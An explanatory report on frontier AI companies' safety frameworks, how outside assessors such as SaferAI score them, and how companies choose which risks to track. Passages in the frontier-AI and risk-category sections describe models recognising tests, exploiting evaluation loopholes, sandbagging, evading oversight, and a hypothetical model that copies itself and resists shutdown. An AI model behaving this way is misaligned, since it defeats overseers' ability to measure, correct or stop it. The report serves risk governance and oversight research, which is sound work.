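# Gaps in frontier AI companies' safety frameworks and how systematic risk identification could address them

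## What safety frameworks are and how risk management works

A safety framework is a company's published policy for identifying, assessing and reducing severe risks from its most capable AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) have written such policies since 2023. Each policy sets out which risks the company watches for, the thresholds at which it acts and who makes the decisions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists the three dangers these policies most commonly cover: help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Reviewers who compare the policies with risk management in aviation, nuclear power and finance repeatedly find that companies don't describe how they searched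 for risks, that their thresholds are vague, and that it is often unclear who is responsible for what.

### The if-then rule

Most frameworks are built on if-then rules: if a test shows that a model has ability X, safeguard Y must be in place. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, one such ability is to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The safeguards, which Anthropic calls ASL-3 protections, include classifiers (programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs), access controls for trusted users whom Anthropic exempts from that screening, bounties for outsiders who find ways around it, and security controls.

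The ability in such a rule is called a capability threshold, the level at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. Part of the rule's appeal is that people who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive can still agree on it, because the company has to add the expensive safeguards only if the ability appears.

Not every framework has all the parts. The twelve that METR compared in December 2025 all describe safeguards for deployed models, but only nine use capability thresholds. Nine include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development.

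### From the first policy to the documents now in force

METR introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic put the first one into effect on 19 September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, that version paired levels of capability with required safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. OpenAI (2023) followed with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December, and Google DeepMind with its own framework on 17 May 2024.

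Days later, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish a framework of this kind before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. Four more companies joined afterwards. By METR's count, twelve of the twenty had published a framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Those that had not include IBM, Mistral AI, Samsung and Zhipu AI. The commitments were voluntary and carried no penalty for missing the deadline, although a few jurisdictions have since begun to write parts of the practice into law.

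The if-then rule has also loosened since 2023. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it separated the measures it expects to take whatever its competitors do from a more demanding set that it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the second set that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It kept a narrower promise to delay when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that it is ahead of its competitors. It also added a duty to publish a Risk Report, an overall assessment of the danger from its models, every three to six months. Anthropic's argument has some force when competitors are close behind. But the change makes the "then" half of the rule depend on the company's own assessment of its competitors, which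 outsiders can check much less easily than a test score.

Three companies' documents matter most for what follows. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's approach, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* restates the relevant parts for regulators in California and the European Union. When it published the second document, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation". Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the latest, added a tier of thresholds below the existing ones.

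| Document | Version and date | Risk areas covered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | 2, 15 April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
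| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1, 17 April 2026 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment |

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or threats. A misaligned system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down an AI system.

### The vocabulary of risk

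Safety engineers were using the basic terms of risk management long before language models existed. For example, a warehouse might use ammonia, a toxic gas, as its refrigerant. The ammonia is a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm. If a valve seal fails and gas escapes, the leak is the event. If a worker breathes the gas and is injured, the injury is the consequence. Severity is how bad the consequence is, from a sore throat to a death, and likelihood is how probable it is over a stated period. The whole chain from the ammonia to the injured worker is a risk scenario.

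Suppose, using invented numbers, that seals fail once every 20 years and that half of all leaks would seriously injure someone if nothing stopped them. The inherent risk, meaning the risk before any safeguards, is then one serious injury every 40 years. The owner installs gas detectors that close a shut-off valve, and these stop nine in ten leaks before the gas reaches anyone. The residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, is one serious injury every 400 years.

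Whether 400 years is good enough depends on the owner's risk tolerance, which is the most risk the owner will accept, ideally stated as a probability and a severity of harm. An owner who tolerates only one serious injury in 1,000 years would need detectors that stop 24 leaks in 25.

The warehouse owner can't wait 1,000 years to find out, so they track things they can measure this month. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of how high a risk is, such as the number of worn seals found at an inspection. For an AI model, it might be a score on a test of weapons-related knowledge. A key control indicator is a measurable sign of how well a safeguard works. In the warehouse, it could be the share of drills in which the detector closes the valve in time. For a model, it could be the share of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safeguards) that a classifier blocks.

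### The risk management cycle

ISO 31000, a general guideline from the International Organization for Standardization (current edition 2018), arranges these ideas into a cycle that any organisation can follow. The warehouse owner first sets the scope and criteria, deciding which site and kinds of harm to consider and how much risk is tolerable. The next step is risk identification, which means finding and describing what could go wrong before anyone estimates how likely or bad it is. Those estimates are made in the analysis step. In the evaluation step, the owner compares them with the criteria and decides which risks need action. Treatment means taking that action, such as fitting detectors, switching to a less toxic refrigerant or closing the site. The owner then monitors and reviews the results, and uses what they learn to revise the earlier steps. They consult others and keep records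 throughout.

Google DeepMind follows nearly the same order. Its staff identify risks from internal lists, their own expertise and outside research. They then assess inherent risk by testing a new model against the capability thresholds before its first external release. They set "alert thresholds" slightly lower so that a model does not cross a capability threshold between rounds of tests. They then mitigate the risks, assess the residual risk and decide whether to accept it. For the higher tier of thresholds, the company also requires a safety case, which is a reasoned argument, open to assessment, that the risk has been reduced to an acceptable level.

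Google DeepMind's approach differs from the warehouse owner's mainly in its criteria. The owner could compare one injury in 400 years with one in 1,000. Google DeepMind relies mostly on capability levels and on a judgement that residual risk is "acceptable", based on factors such as the strength of the safeguards, the scale of the release and what other companies' models can already do.

### Why identification comes first

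Every later step in the cycle uses the list of risks drawn up during identification. If nobody at the warehouse has written down that a forklift could hit the pipework, nobody will put a barrier in front of the pipes or inspect them for dents. The risk also won't have a risk owner, the named person responsible for keeping it within its limit.

Google DeepMind's framework has the same dependence. A model that reaches none of the listed capability levels counts as an acceptable risk for further development and deployment, because it should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to severe harm. That inference is sound only if the list covers the ways severe harm could occur. The company says it keeps looking for other risk areas and will update its approach, but until it does, a model that is dangerous only in an unlisted way still counts as an acceptable risk.

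Companies differ in which risks they set thresholds for. Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation, meaning the misuse of a highly persuasive model to cause large-scale harm. Anthropic's table of thresholds does not include manipulation. Anthropic handles concerns outside its policy through its usage rules and its research on social effects, and it may well test for manipulation there, but no result would cross a threshold in the table.

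Omissions are also harder to correct than bad estimates. If the warehouse owner thinks seals fail once in 20 years and they fail every two years, the inspection records will show it fairly soon, because someone is already checking the seals. There are no records for the forklift, so the owner may not learn about that risk until there is an accident.

### What is different about frontier AI

A real warehouse owner could take the failure rate of seals from the records of many similar plants, but nobody has comparable records for catastrophes that an AI model helped to cause. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this an "evidence dilemma" in the second *International AI Safety Report*. Capabilities grow quickly while evidence about the risks arrives slowly, so policymakers can act too early and entrench measures that do not work, or wait and leave society exposed. Companies face a similar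 problem in their own assessments. In its policy's change log, Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached the threshold for automated AI research, and that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Language models are also difficult to assess because they have so many uses. An ammonia plant does one job and an engineer can trace every pipe, whereas a language model will attempt most of what its users ask, and they can connect it to tools its developer never tried. Google DeepMind therefore tries to test models with added software and extra computing power, since outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out an ability than the company's own testers did. Such testing is easy to get wrong. Anthropic reported, after the first year of its policy, that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques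 such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of having seriously underestimated a model's abilities was low.

The speed of AI development also makes risk management harder. Engineers normally deal with uncertainty by leaving a margin, and Anthropic's first policy had one: tests were supposed to give warning while a model was still a sixfold scale-up short of danger. After a year the company found that its techniques could not predict that distance with confidence, and it fell back on observation and rough forecasts. The pace has since increased, and Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces later events through the company's filings with the US securities regulator. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant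 acceleration in its own development until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. By 10 November it had determined that its threshold for AI-driven acceleration of AI research had been met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A review every year or two, which may suit a refrigeration plant, would have missed all of these developments.

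The last difference is that a model may behave differently when it is being tested, whereas a worn seal in the warehouse leaks at the same rate whether or not an inspector is in the room. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among the limits of its analysis the possibility that this awareness of testing is more widespread than the company believes. An evaluator therefore cannot tell from a low score alone whether a model lacks an ability or has it but did not show it in the test. In April 2026 Google DeepMind set a separate threshold for this problem. A model reaches it when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out the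 model significantly undermining human control. The company then periodically assesses the model's misalignment risk, including the risk from high-stakes use by its own staff.

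## How outside assessors measure the gaps

Outsiders judging how well a company manages severe risks have to start from what it publishes. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has examined these documents in the most detail. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks, as they stood in October 2025, on 65 criteria. Anthropic scores highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scores lowest at 8%, and the median is 18%.

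These look like failing exam marks. Whether they are depends on what a company would have to do to get 100%.

### The yardstick

The criteria come from an earlier SaferAI paper, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which adapts established practice from industries such as nuclear power and aviation for AI developers. The paper divides risk management into four parts, which the later study used as its four dimensions.

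The first is risk identification. A developer starts with published catalogues of AI risks and may leave a risk out only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. Its own staff and outsiders then carry out open-ended red-teaming, or adversarial testing for unforeseen dangers. Finally, the developer builds risk models that lay out step by step how each danger could cause harm.

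The next step is risk analysis and evaluation, which starts with setting a risk tolerance. In aviation, the regulator sets it. The US Federal Aviation Administration wants catastrophic failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours. Harm from AI is harder to count, so for now Campos and colleagues would accept a tolerance stated as a scenario and its probability, such as a chance of no more than 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The developer then chooses key risk indicators and key control indicators in pairs. The tolerance and the level of risk together determine the minimum strength of the safeguard, as they did for the warehouse owner's gas detectors. If the safeguards can't reach that strength, development stops until they can.

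Risk treatment covers the safeguards: security against model theft, controls against misuse, and assurance processes, which supply evidence that a model able to cause harm will not do so. Under risk governance, each risk has an owner, the board oversees senior management's decisions, and auditors are independent enough to challenge them.

A score of 100% would therefore mean that a company had committed in writing to all of this, in exemplary detail. Stelling and colleagues call the standard aspirational and do not suggest that any AI developer could meet it today. They also scored only AI companies, so there is no airline or reactor operator's score to compare with Anthropic's 34%. The scores are useful for comparing AI companies and finding the weakest parts of their policies, but they are a poor guide to how far AI lags behind aviation.

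### From a sentence in a policy to a score

Assessors use a checklist for each criterion and give the framework one of seven scores: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. Zero means the framework never mentions the practice, 10% means it barely acknowledges it, and 50% means it has a structured approach with important gaps. The scores are closer together at the ends of the scale because distinguishing no mention from a passing mention takes more precision than grading the middle.

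A company that writes "we may consider" a measure scores lower than one that writes "we will", because one purpose of a framework is to commit the company before the danger arrives. Two companies lost points for weakening their wording when they rewrote their frameworks during the study. In February 2025, xAI committed to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases. It changed this to "we may notify" in its August version, and its score for escalation procedures fell. Google DeepMind wrote in its second version that its safety cases "will be updated" through red-teaming and revised threat models. It changed this to "may be updated if deemed necessary" in the third, which also lowered its score.

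A company could object that it is still learning which measures work, and that a firm promise about an untested safeguard might commit it to doing the wrong thing. Stelling and colleagues accept that room to change course is valuable in a framework that helps a company develop its own practice, but they consider it a defect in one that lets outsiders hold the company to account. They find that current documents suit the first purpose better. Some of their criteria also let a company make up for soft wording by having third parties verify what it does.

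The assessors then combine the scores using weights that reflect their own view of what matters most. Within risk identification, for instance, coverage of known risks counts for 40%, the search for unknown risks for 20% and risk modelling for 40%. OpenAI scored 63%, 0% and 18% on these, for a weighted score of 32%. Each of the four dimensions makes up a quarter of the total.

The search for unknown risks makes up 5% of the total score, a fifth of a category that counts for a quarter. Stelling and colleagues name it among the most critical gaps in the industry, and no company scores above 10% on it. Yet a company that went from zero to a perfect score on it would gain only five points overall, so the totals are a poor guide to how well companies identify risks.

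One researcher drafted the scores for the first three dimensions and another drafted those for governance. Two more then checked the scores for consistency. The team published over 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions along with the scores. Scoring still requires judgement, particularly between neighbouring steps such as 25% and 50%, but a reader who disagrees can find the relevant passage.

### What the twelve companies scored

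| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
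| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

No company reaches 50% in any dimension, and eight of the twelve have totals of 20% or less. The totals also hide uneven scores across dimensions. xAI matches Google DeepMind on identifying and analysing risks but gets only 5% for treating them, because its framework describes dangers in some detail but contains little on safeguards. Microsoft gets 28% for treatment but 7% for identification. Its framework describes safeguards but contains little on how the company searches for the risks they should address.

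### The peer ceiling

Low scores against an aspirational standard might only mean that the standard is out of reach. To check this, Stelling and colleagues calculate a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get under the usual weights if it copied the highest-scoring existing commitment on every criterion.

Suppose there were only two companies and three criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Company A | Company B | Best score |
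|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names risk owners | 50% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Commits to outside audits | 30% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Protects whistleblowers | 20% | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| Weighted total | | 43% | 37% | 67% |

Company A could reach 67% by adopting Company B's existing commitment to audits. For the twelve real companies, the published ceiling is 51%, nearly three times the median score.

One published figure appears to be wrong, however. The ceiling for risk analysis and evaluation is given as 28%, the same as OpenAI's score in that dimension. That could be right only if no company beat OpenAI on any criterion there, but several did. Meta, for example, describes its risk tolerance more fully, and G42 sets clearer security targets. The calculation seems to have used the highest total in the dimension instead of the highest score on each criterion. In the example above, this mistake would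 give 43% instead of 67%.

The paper's appendix provides the figures needed to redo the calculation. Setting a risk tolerance has a weight of 35% and a ceiling of 23%, while turning the tolerance into thresholds has a weight of 65% and a ceiling of 48%. Their weighted average is about 39%, which raises the overall ceiling to about 54%. These figures are approximate because the appendix still contains some slightly older scores.

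| Dimension | Median | Peer ceiling | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (recalculated: about 39%) | 11 (about 22) |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Overall | 18% | 51% (recalculated: about 54%) | 33 (about 36) |

### Unadopted or uninvented?

Stelling and colleagues tentatively describe governance as an adoption problem and risk analysis as an innovation problem. Governance has a high ceiling and a low median, so good practices exist but most companies haven't adopted them. Risk analysis has a low ceiling, so perhaps nobody has worked out how to do it well. If this is right, pressure on companies would help with governance, and research would help with risk analysis.

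The governance half of the argument is well supported. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had risk officers, board risk committees and internal auditors, and an AI company can appoint them without any scientific advance. The size of the gap is less certain. The ceiling is the highest of twelve scores on each criterion, so it will tend to reflect the assessors' more generous judgements. It also combines scores from companies in very different positions. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company outside the five that the study counts as leading in capability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). The leaders may have something to learn from the others, but the study notes that a company with less capable models may also find it easier to make ambitious promises, since it faces less pressure to carry them out.

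The risk analysis half of the claim is less well supported. With the corrected figure, risk analysis still has the lowest ceiling and the smallest gap, but the gap is twice as large as published, so companies could improve more by copying one another than it first appeared. The weakness is also mainly in setting a risk tolerance, where the ceiling is 23%. The ceiling for turning a tolerance into thresholds is 48%, about the same as for risk identification as a whole.

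But any company could already write down a tolerance, such as the 10% example from Campos and colleagues. Nobody can yet show with confidence that a model stays within such a limit, because there are no failure records to calculate from. A company might reasonably see little point in setting a number it can't check. It might also not want to be on record as accepting a particular chance of mass death, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments can create legal exposure. So the low ceiling reflects some mixture of missing science and reluctance, and the scores don't distinguish between the two.

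The best score for a practice can be low even when methods for it exist. For the search for unknown risks, the best score is 10%, lower than for almost anything else in the study, but companies knew of at least some ways to search and did not commit to them. Anthropic published work on open-ended red-teaming in 2022. The trial version of OpenAI's framework in 2023 included a dedicated workstream for finding new categories of risk, but OpenAI later dropped it from the document.

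### Other scorecards, and the case of Meta and Google DeepMind

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers much more than safety frameworks. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gave seven outside experts evidence it had collected on nine companies up to 3 June. The evidence covers 37 indicators in six domains, including safety test results, whistleblowing policies, military work and technical research. Each expert decided how much each indicator should count, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F.

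Some of the indicators have little to do with how a company manages risk. One is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. Another is whether it answered the institute's questionnaire.

In the safety frameworks domain, the most relevant one here, Anthropic has a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The top two are the same as in SaferAI's study, but this is limited confirmation because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence for this domain. Only the grading was independent. SaferAI left out Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud because they have published no framework, whereas the index gives each a D- that largely reflects the Chinese regulations they operate under.

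The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman produced a third scorecard, AI Lab Watch, and last updated it in September 2025. It also treats the framework as one of several components.

The assessors disagree most visibly about Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch gives Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Meta a D and Google DeepMind a C.

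Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each assessment counts. They read only the frameworks. Meta's has more explicit commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". The other two assessments also give credit for other evidence, such as published safety research and model cards (the documents that describe a model and its test results).

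That explains most of the gap but probably not all of it. In the 2026 index, Google DeepMind is slightly ahead of Meta even in the domain on frameworks, which uses SaferAI's own indicators. The experts could weigh those indicators differently, and they had newer evidence, including further changes to Google DeepMind's framework. SaferAI's one-point difference would also reverse if risk treatment counted for twice as much as each of the other dimensions, with Google DeepMind leading by 21.6% to 21%. It seems fairest to call the two companies level on their documents and Google DeepMind ahead on the rest.

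### Limits of the scores

The largest limitation is that SaferAI scored documents rather than practice. A company may do more than it writes down, or less, as when xAI released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues left out research papers and model cards, partly because a paper may describe an experiment that the company has since abandoned, and partly because large companies publish more and would gain an advantage. This makes the comparison fairer but less informative about what companies do.

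The scores also do not measure how good a described process is. A company could earn full credit for a clear capability threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model, or for a commitment to outside audits even if the auditor it hires lacks the expertise.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism about controlling advanced AI, makes the more basic objection that the frameworks imply unreasonable confidence. An if-then rule does assume that tests will find a dangerous ability and that a working safeguard will be ready when they do. SaferAI's criteria cover part of this problem because they include proof that safeguards are sufficient, which no company supplies. But the criteria mostly reward a company for describing its process more fully, and a fuller description of an unreliable process could make the company's confidence look more justified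 than it is.

SaferAI wrote the scoring criteria, and several of the same people applied them. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. The authors disclose this and publish their reasons, and nothing suggests that they favoured G42. But a framework written with help from the people who designed the criteria ought to score well on them, so G42's 24% is weak evidence that the company manages risk better than those below it.

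The study also predates several policy changes. It scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, before the February 2026 rewrite dropped the unilateral promise to pause. It doesn't cover OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 or version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework either. These changes may affect the totals less than the attention they received suggests. The criterion on halting development makes up about 3% of the total, and Anthropic scored 50% on it. A zero would lower Anthropic's total by less than two points. That would be enough to put it behind OpenAI, although its new Risk Reports might win back some of the loss.

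SaferAI released another round of ratings in July 2025, also with 65 criteria, which Semafor covered in *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). The Future of Life Institute dates SaferAI's most recent update to July 2026. The institute's own reviewers say the newer frameworks are fuller than earlier ones but still have familiar problems. They recommend that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones and that Google DeepMind clarify who can halt a deployment.

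## How companies choose the risks they track

Of the four dimensions that SaferAI scored, companies did worst on risk identification, with a median of 16%. Risk identification involves searching for possible risks and then deciding which ones to track. Companies publish a fair amount about how they decide, including formal criteria from OpenAI and Meta, but very little about how they search. When a risk is missing from a company's list, an outsider usually can't tell whether the company rejected it or never thought of it.

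### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI keeps a short list of Tracked Categories, the capabilities it measures for every release its framework covers. The list includes capabilities that create a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Each term has its own definition, and a few examples (some invented) show how much each one excludes.

A risk is plausible if someone can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm. For example, a person with basic training in biology might use a model to help make a known pathogen. The pathway is clear because OpenAI divides this process into five stages, from the first idea to the release, and tests how much a model helps along the way. Under this definition, a risk can be plausible even if its pathway is very unlikely, but not if nobody has worked out the pathway yet.

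OpenAI considers a risk measurable if it can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for harm. Biological risks meet this standard because experts can write questions about laboratory troubleshooting and compare the answers with a specialist's. OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear and radiological threats in April 2025, partly because the risk from nuclear weapons does not meet the standard. It explained that nobody can fully study weapons development outside a classified setting. It also cited physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material.

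OpenAI counts a risk as severe if it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. If a model helped criminals defraud a million people of $2,000 each, the loss would be $2 billion, only about 1% of the economic damage OpenAI's definition requires.

An outcome is net new if nobody could have achieved it with 2021 tools at the same scale, at the same cost or with the same people. For example, two people breaking into hundreds of well-defended companies in a week would be net new, whereas phishing emails already existed. The conditions on scale and cost matter a great deal because almost any old crime becomes net new once a model makes it cheap enough.

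The last criterion requires that people feel the harm at once or that nobody can feasibly undo it. An engineered epidemic qualifies. If people came to rely on chatbots for company and lost most of their friendships over ten years, the damage could be very large. But it would probably fail the test, because it would be gradual and someone could still do something about it at any given moment. By the time anyone agreed it had happened, though, it might be hard to reverse.

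OpenAI requires a risk to meet all five criteria, but it applies them with some flexibility. It tracks AI self-improvement because a fast acceleration in capabilities could have irreversible consequences. The acceleration would cause harm indirectly, by bringing on other dangers faster than people could respond.

OpenAI says it drew partly on Meta's framework for these criteria. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) contains a similar set. The forum is an industry body whose members at the time included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

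| OpenAI | Meta | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Plausible | Credible pathway to extreme harm |
| Severe | Catastrophic | Severity and scale |
| Net new | Net new | Heightened marginal risk |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Irreparable | Velocity and irreversibility |
| Measurable | (none) | (none) |

### Risks that nobody can test for yet

Only OpenAI requires a risk to be measurable. New dangers tend to appear before good tests for them exist, so a company that tracks only what it can measure will tend to add risks late.

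OpenAI has a second list of risks, which it calls Research Categories. The five categories are long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately doing worse on a test than in real use), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats. For each, OpenAI promises to develop its threat models, work on ways to measure the capability and share summaries of its findings "where feasible". Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders that recommends safeguards, periodically reviews the results.

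A risk that doesn't meet the criterion can still appear in the framework, but the criterion affects whether a finding can delay a release. A Tracked Category has thresholds, and OpenAI may not deploy a model that crosses one until the safeguards are in place. A Research Category has only a "potential response". Some of these responses would make a difference. For long-range autonomy, the response is to require a report on safeguards against misalignment if a model has reached a high level in any Tracked Category. But if a model can copy itself, pay for its own computing and resist shutdown while staying below every tracked threshold, the listed response is to convert that ability into a Tracked Category. OpenAI would then be writing the thresholds after the model already exists.

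OpenAI has options between ignoring a threshold nobody can measure and stopping all work just in case, although it could fairly reply that such a threshold is an empty promise. It already uses one of these options. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI reports that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. For sandbagging, it suggests assuming a conservative upper bound on the model's true capabilities. The company could extend the same caution to the other Research Categories, for example by limiting a model's access to money and servers until there is a reliable test for replication.

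Dropping the criterion would not necessarily make lists of tracked risks longer. Meta does not use it and names only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons as its most urgent areas, fewer than OpenAI tracks.

### Persuasion and manipulation

OpenAI's trial framework of December 2023 included persuasion as one of its four categories and defined four levels of risk for it. A low-risk model's writing would be about as persuasive as a low-quality article, and a medium-risk model's would match a typical newspaper op-ed. A high-risk model would be as effective as a "country-wide change agent", and a critical-risk model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

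In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories. It wrote that many of the problems needed solutions at the level of society, and that it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its products for political campaigning and its investigations of influence operations. It didn't go through its five criteria, and wrote only that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". The same sentence refers to OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so persuasion probably failed the criterion on severity. But OpenAI published no analysis to support this, and the answer isn't obvious, because a manipulated election would not kill thousands of people directly but could lead to a war that did. With a written reason, readers would at least know whether OpenAI counts such indirect harm.

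Thirteen months later, OpenAI listed manipulation as a risk again, this time in its Frontier Governance Framework. One of the framework's four risk categories is harmful manipulation, or the "strategic distortion of human behavior", which includes influence operations and election interference. The most likely reason is that OpenAI wrote this framework partly to comply with the European Union's code of practice, which requires companies to always treat manipulation as a risk. The Preparedness Framework still has no persuasion category. OpenAI therefore keeps two lists of risks, and their severity thresholds, measured in money, differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

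Even on the second list, manipulation has a weaker position than the other risks. OpenAI sets out tiers of capability for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and sets no tiers, because it believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. This reasoning has some merit, since an influence operation also needs accounts, an audience and money, which a test of the model alone doesn't include. But without tiers, no defined test result would call for stronger safeguards before release. Google DeepMind also labels its work on manipulation exploratory, but it has written a threshold. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that a model reaches this threshold when it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts".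 That wording is vague, but it gives testers a criterion.

### OpenAI's account of its search

The criteria only help with risks that someone has already proposed. OpenAI writes that it has "a variety of structured processes to identify systemic risks" and describes one of them, a "holistic risk assessment process". This process draws on internal research and signals and, "where appropriate", on feedback from academics, independent experts, industry bodies and governments. The 2025 Preparedness Framework has nearly the same passage, but without the European Commission.

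This leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge the search. OpenAI doesn't say what the structured processes are, who runs them or how often. Nor does it say which candidates it has considered or what evidence would be enough to add a category. "Holistic" could describe anything from a careful weighing of everything the staff know to an informal discussion.

The 2023 version was more specific. OpenAI wrote that its list of categories was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and made its Preparedness team responsible for watching for "unknown unknowns" and arguing for new categories to be added to the framework. The team was to report monthly to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership and the board. A proposed change had to include draft wording and the evidence for and against it, and the team could ask for a faster review if a severe risk developed quickly.

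This was still not much of a search method, because the team relied on new research and observed misuse, which mostly reveal dangers that other people have already noticed. But a team was responsible for the work, which had a schedule and a way to reach the board. When OpenAI dropped the workstream, it retained a promise to review the Tracked Categories periodically or when it learns something significant. Such a review can easily become a check on whether the existing categories still make sense.

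### Anthropic's threat models

Anthropic has moved its explanation of how it chooses risks from its policy to its Risk Reports. Version 3.4 of the policy requires each report to document "our criteria for determining which catastrophic risks (i.e., threat models) we assess". Anthropic uses "threat model" to mean a specific way in which an AI model might pose a threat. Because the reports come out regularly, the company can update its criteria as the technology changes, and readers can compare one edition with the next.

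Every report must cover at least the threat models in Anthropic's policy, so the company fixed most of the list before any report had to justify it. The selection criteria show only how staff sorted the candidates they already had. Anthropic promises in general terms to describe how it identifies risks, but its list of what a report must contain doesn't include how staff looked for threat models or which ones they rejected.

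Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report covers "Threat model criteria" in an appendix of about two pages. The 186-page August report assesses the three threat models that the policy already required: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons.

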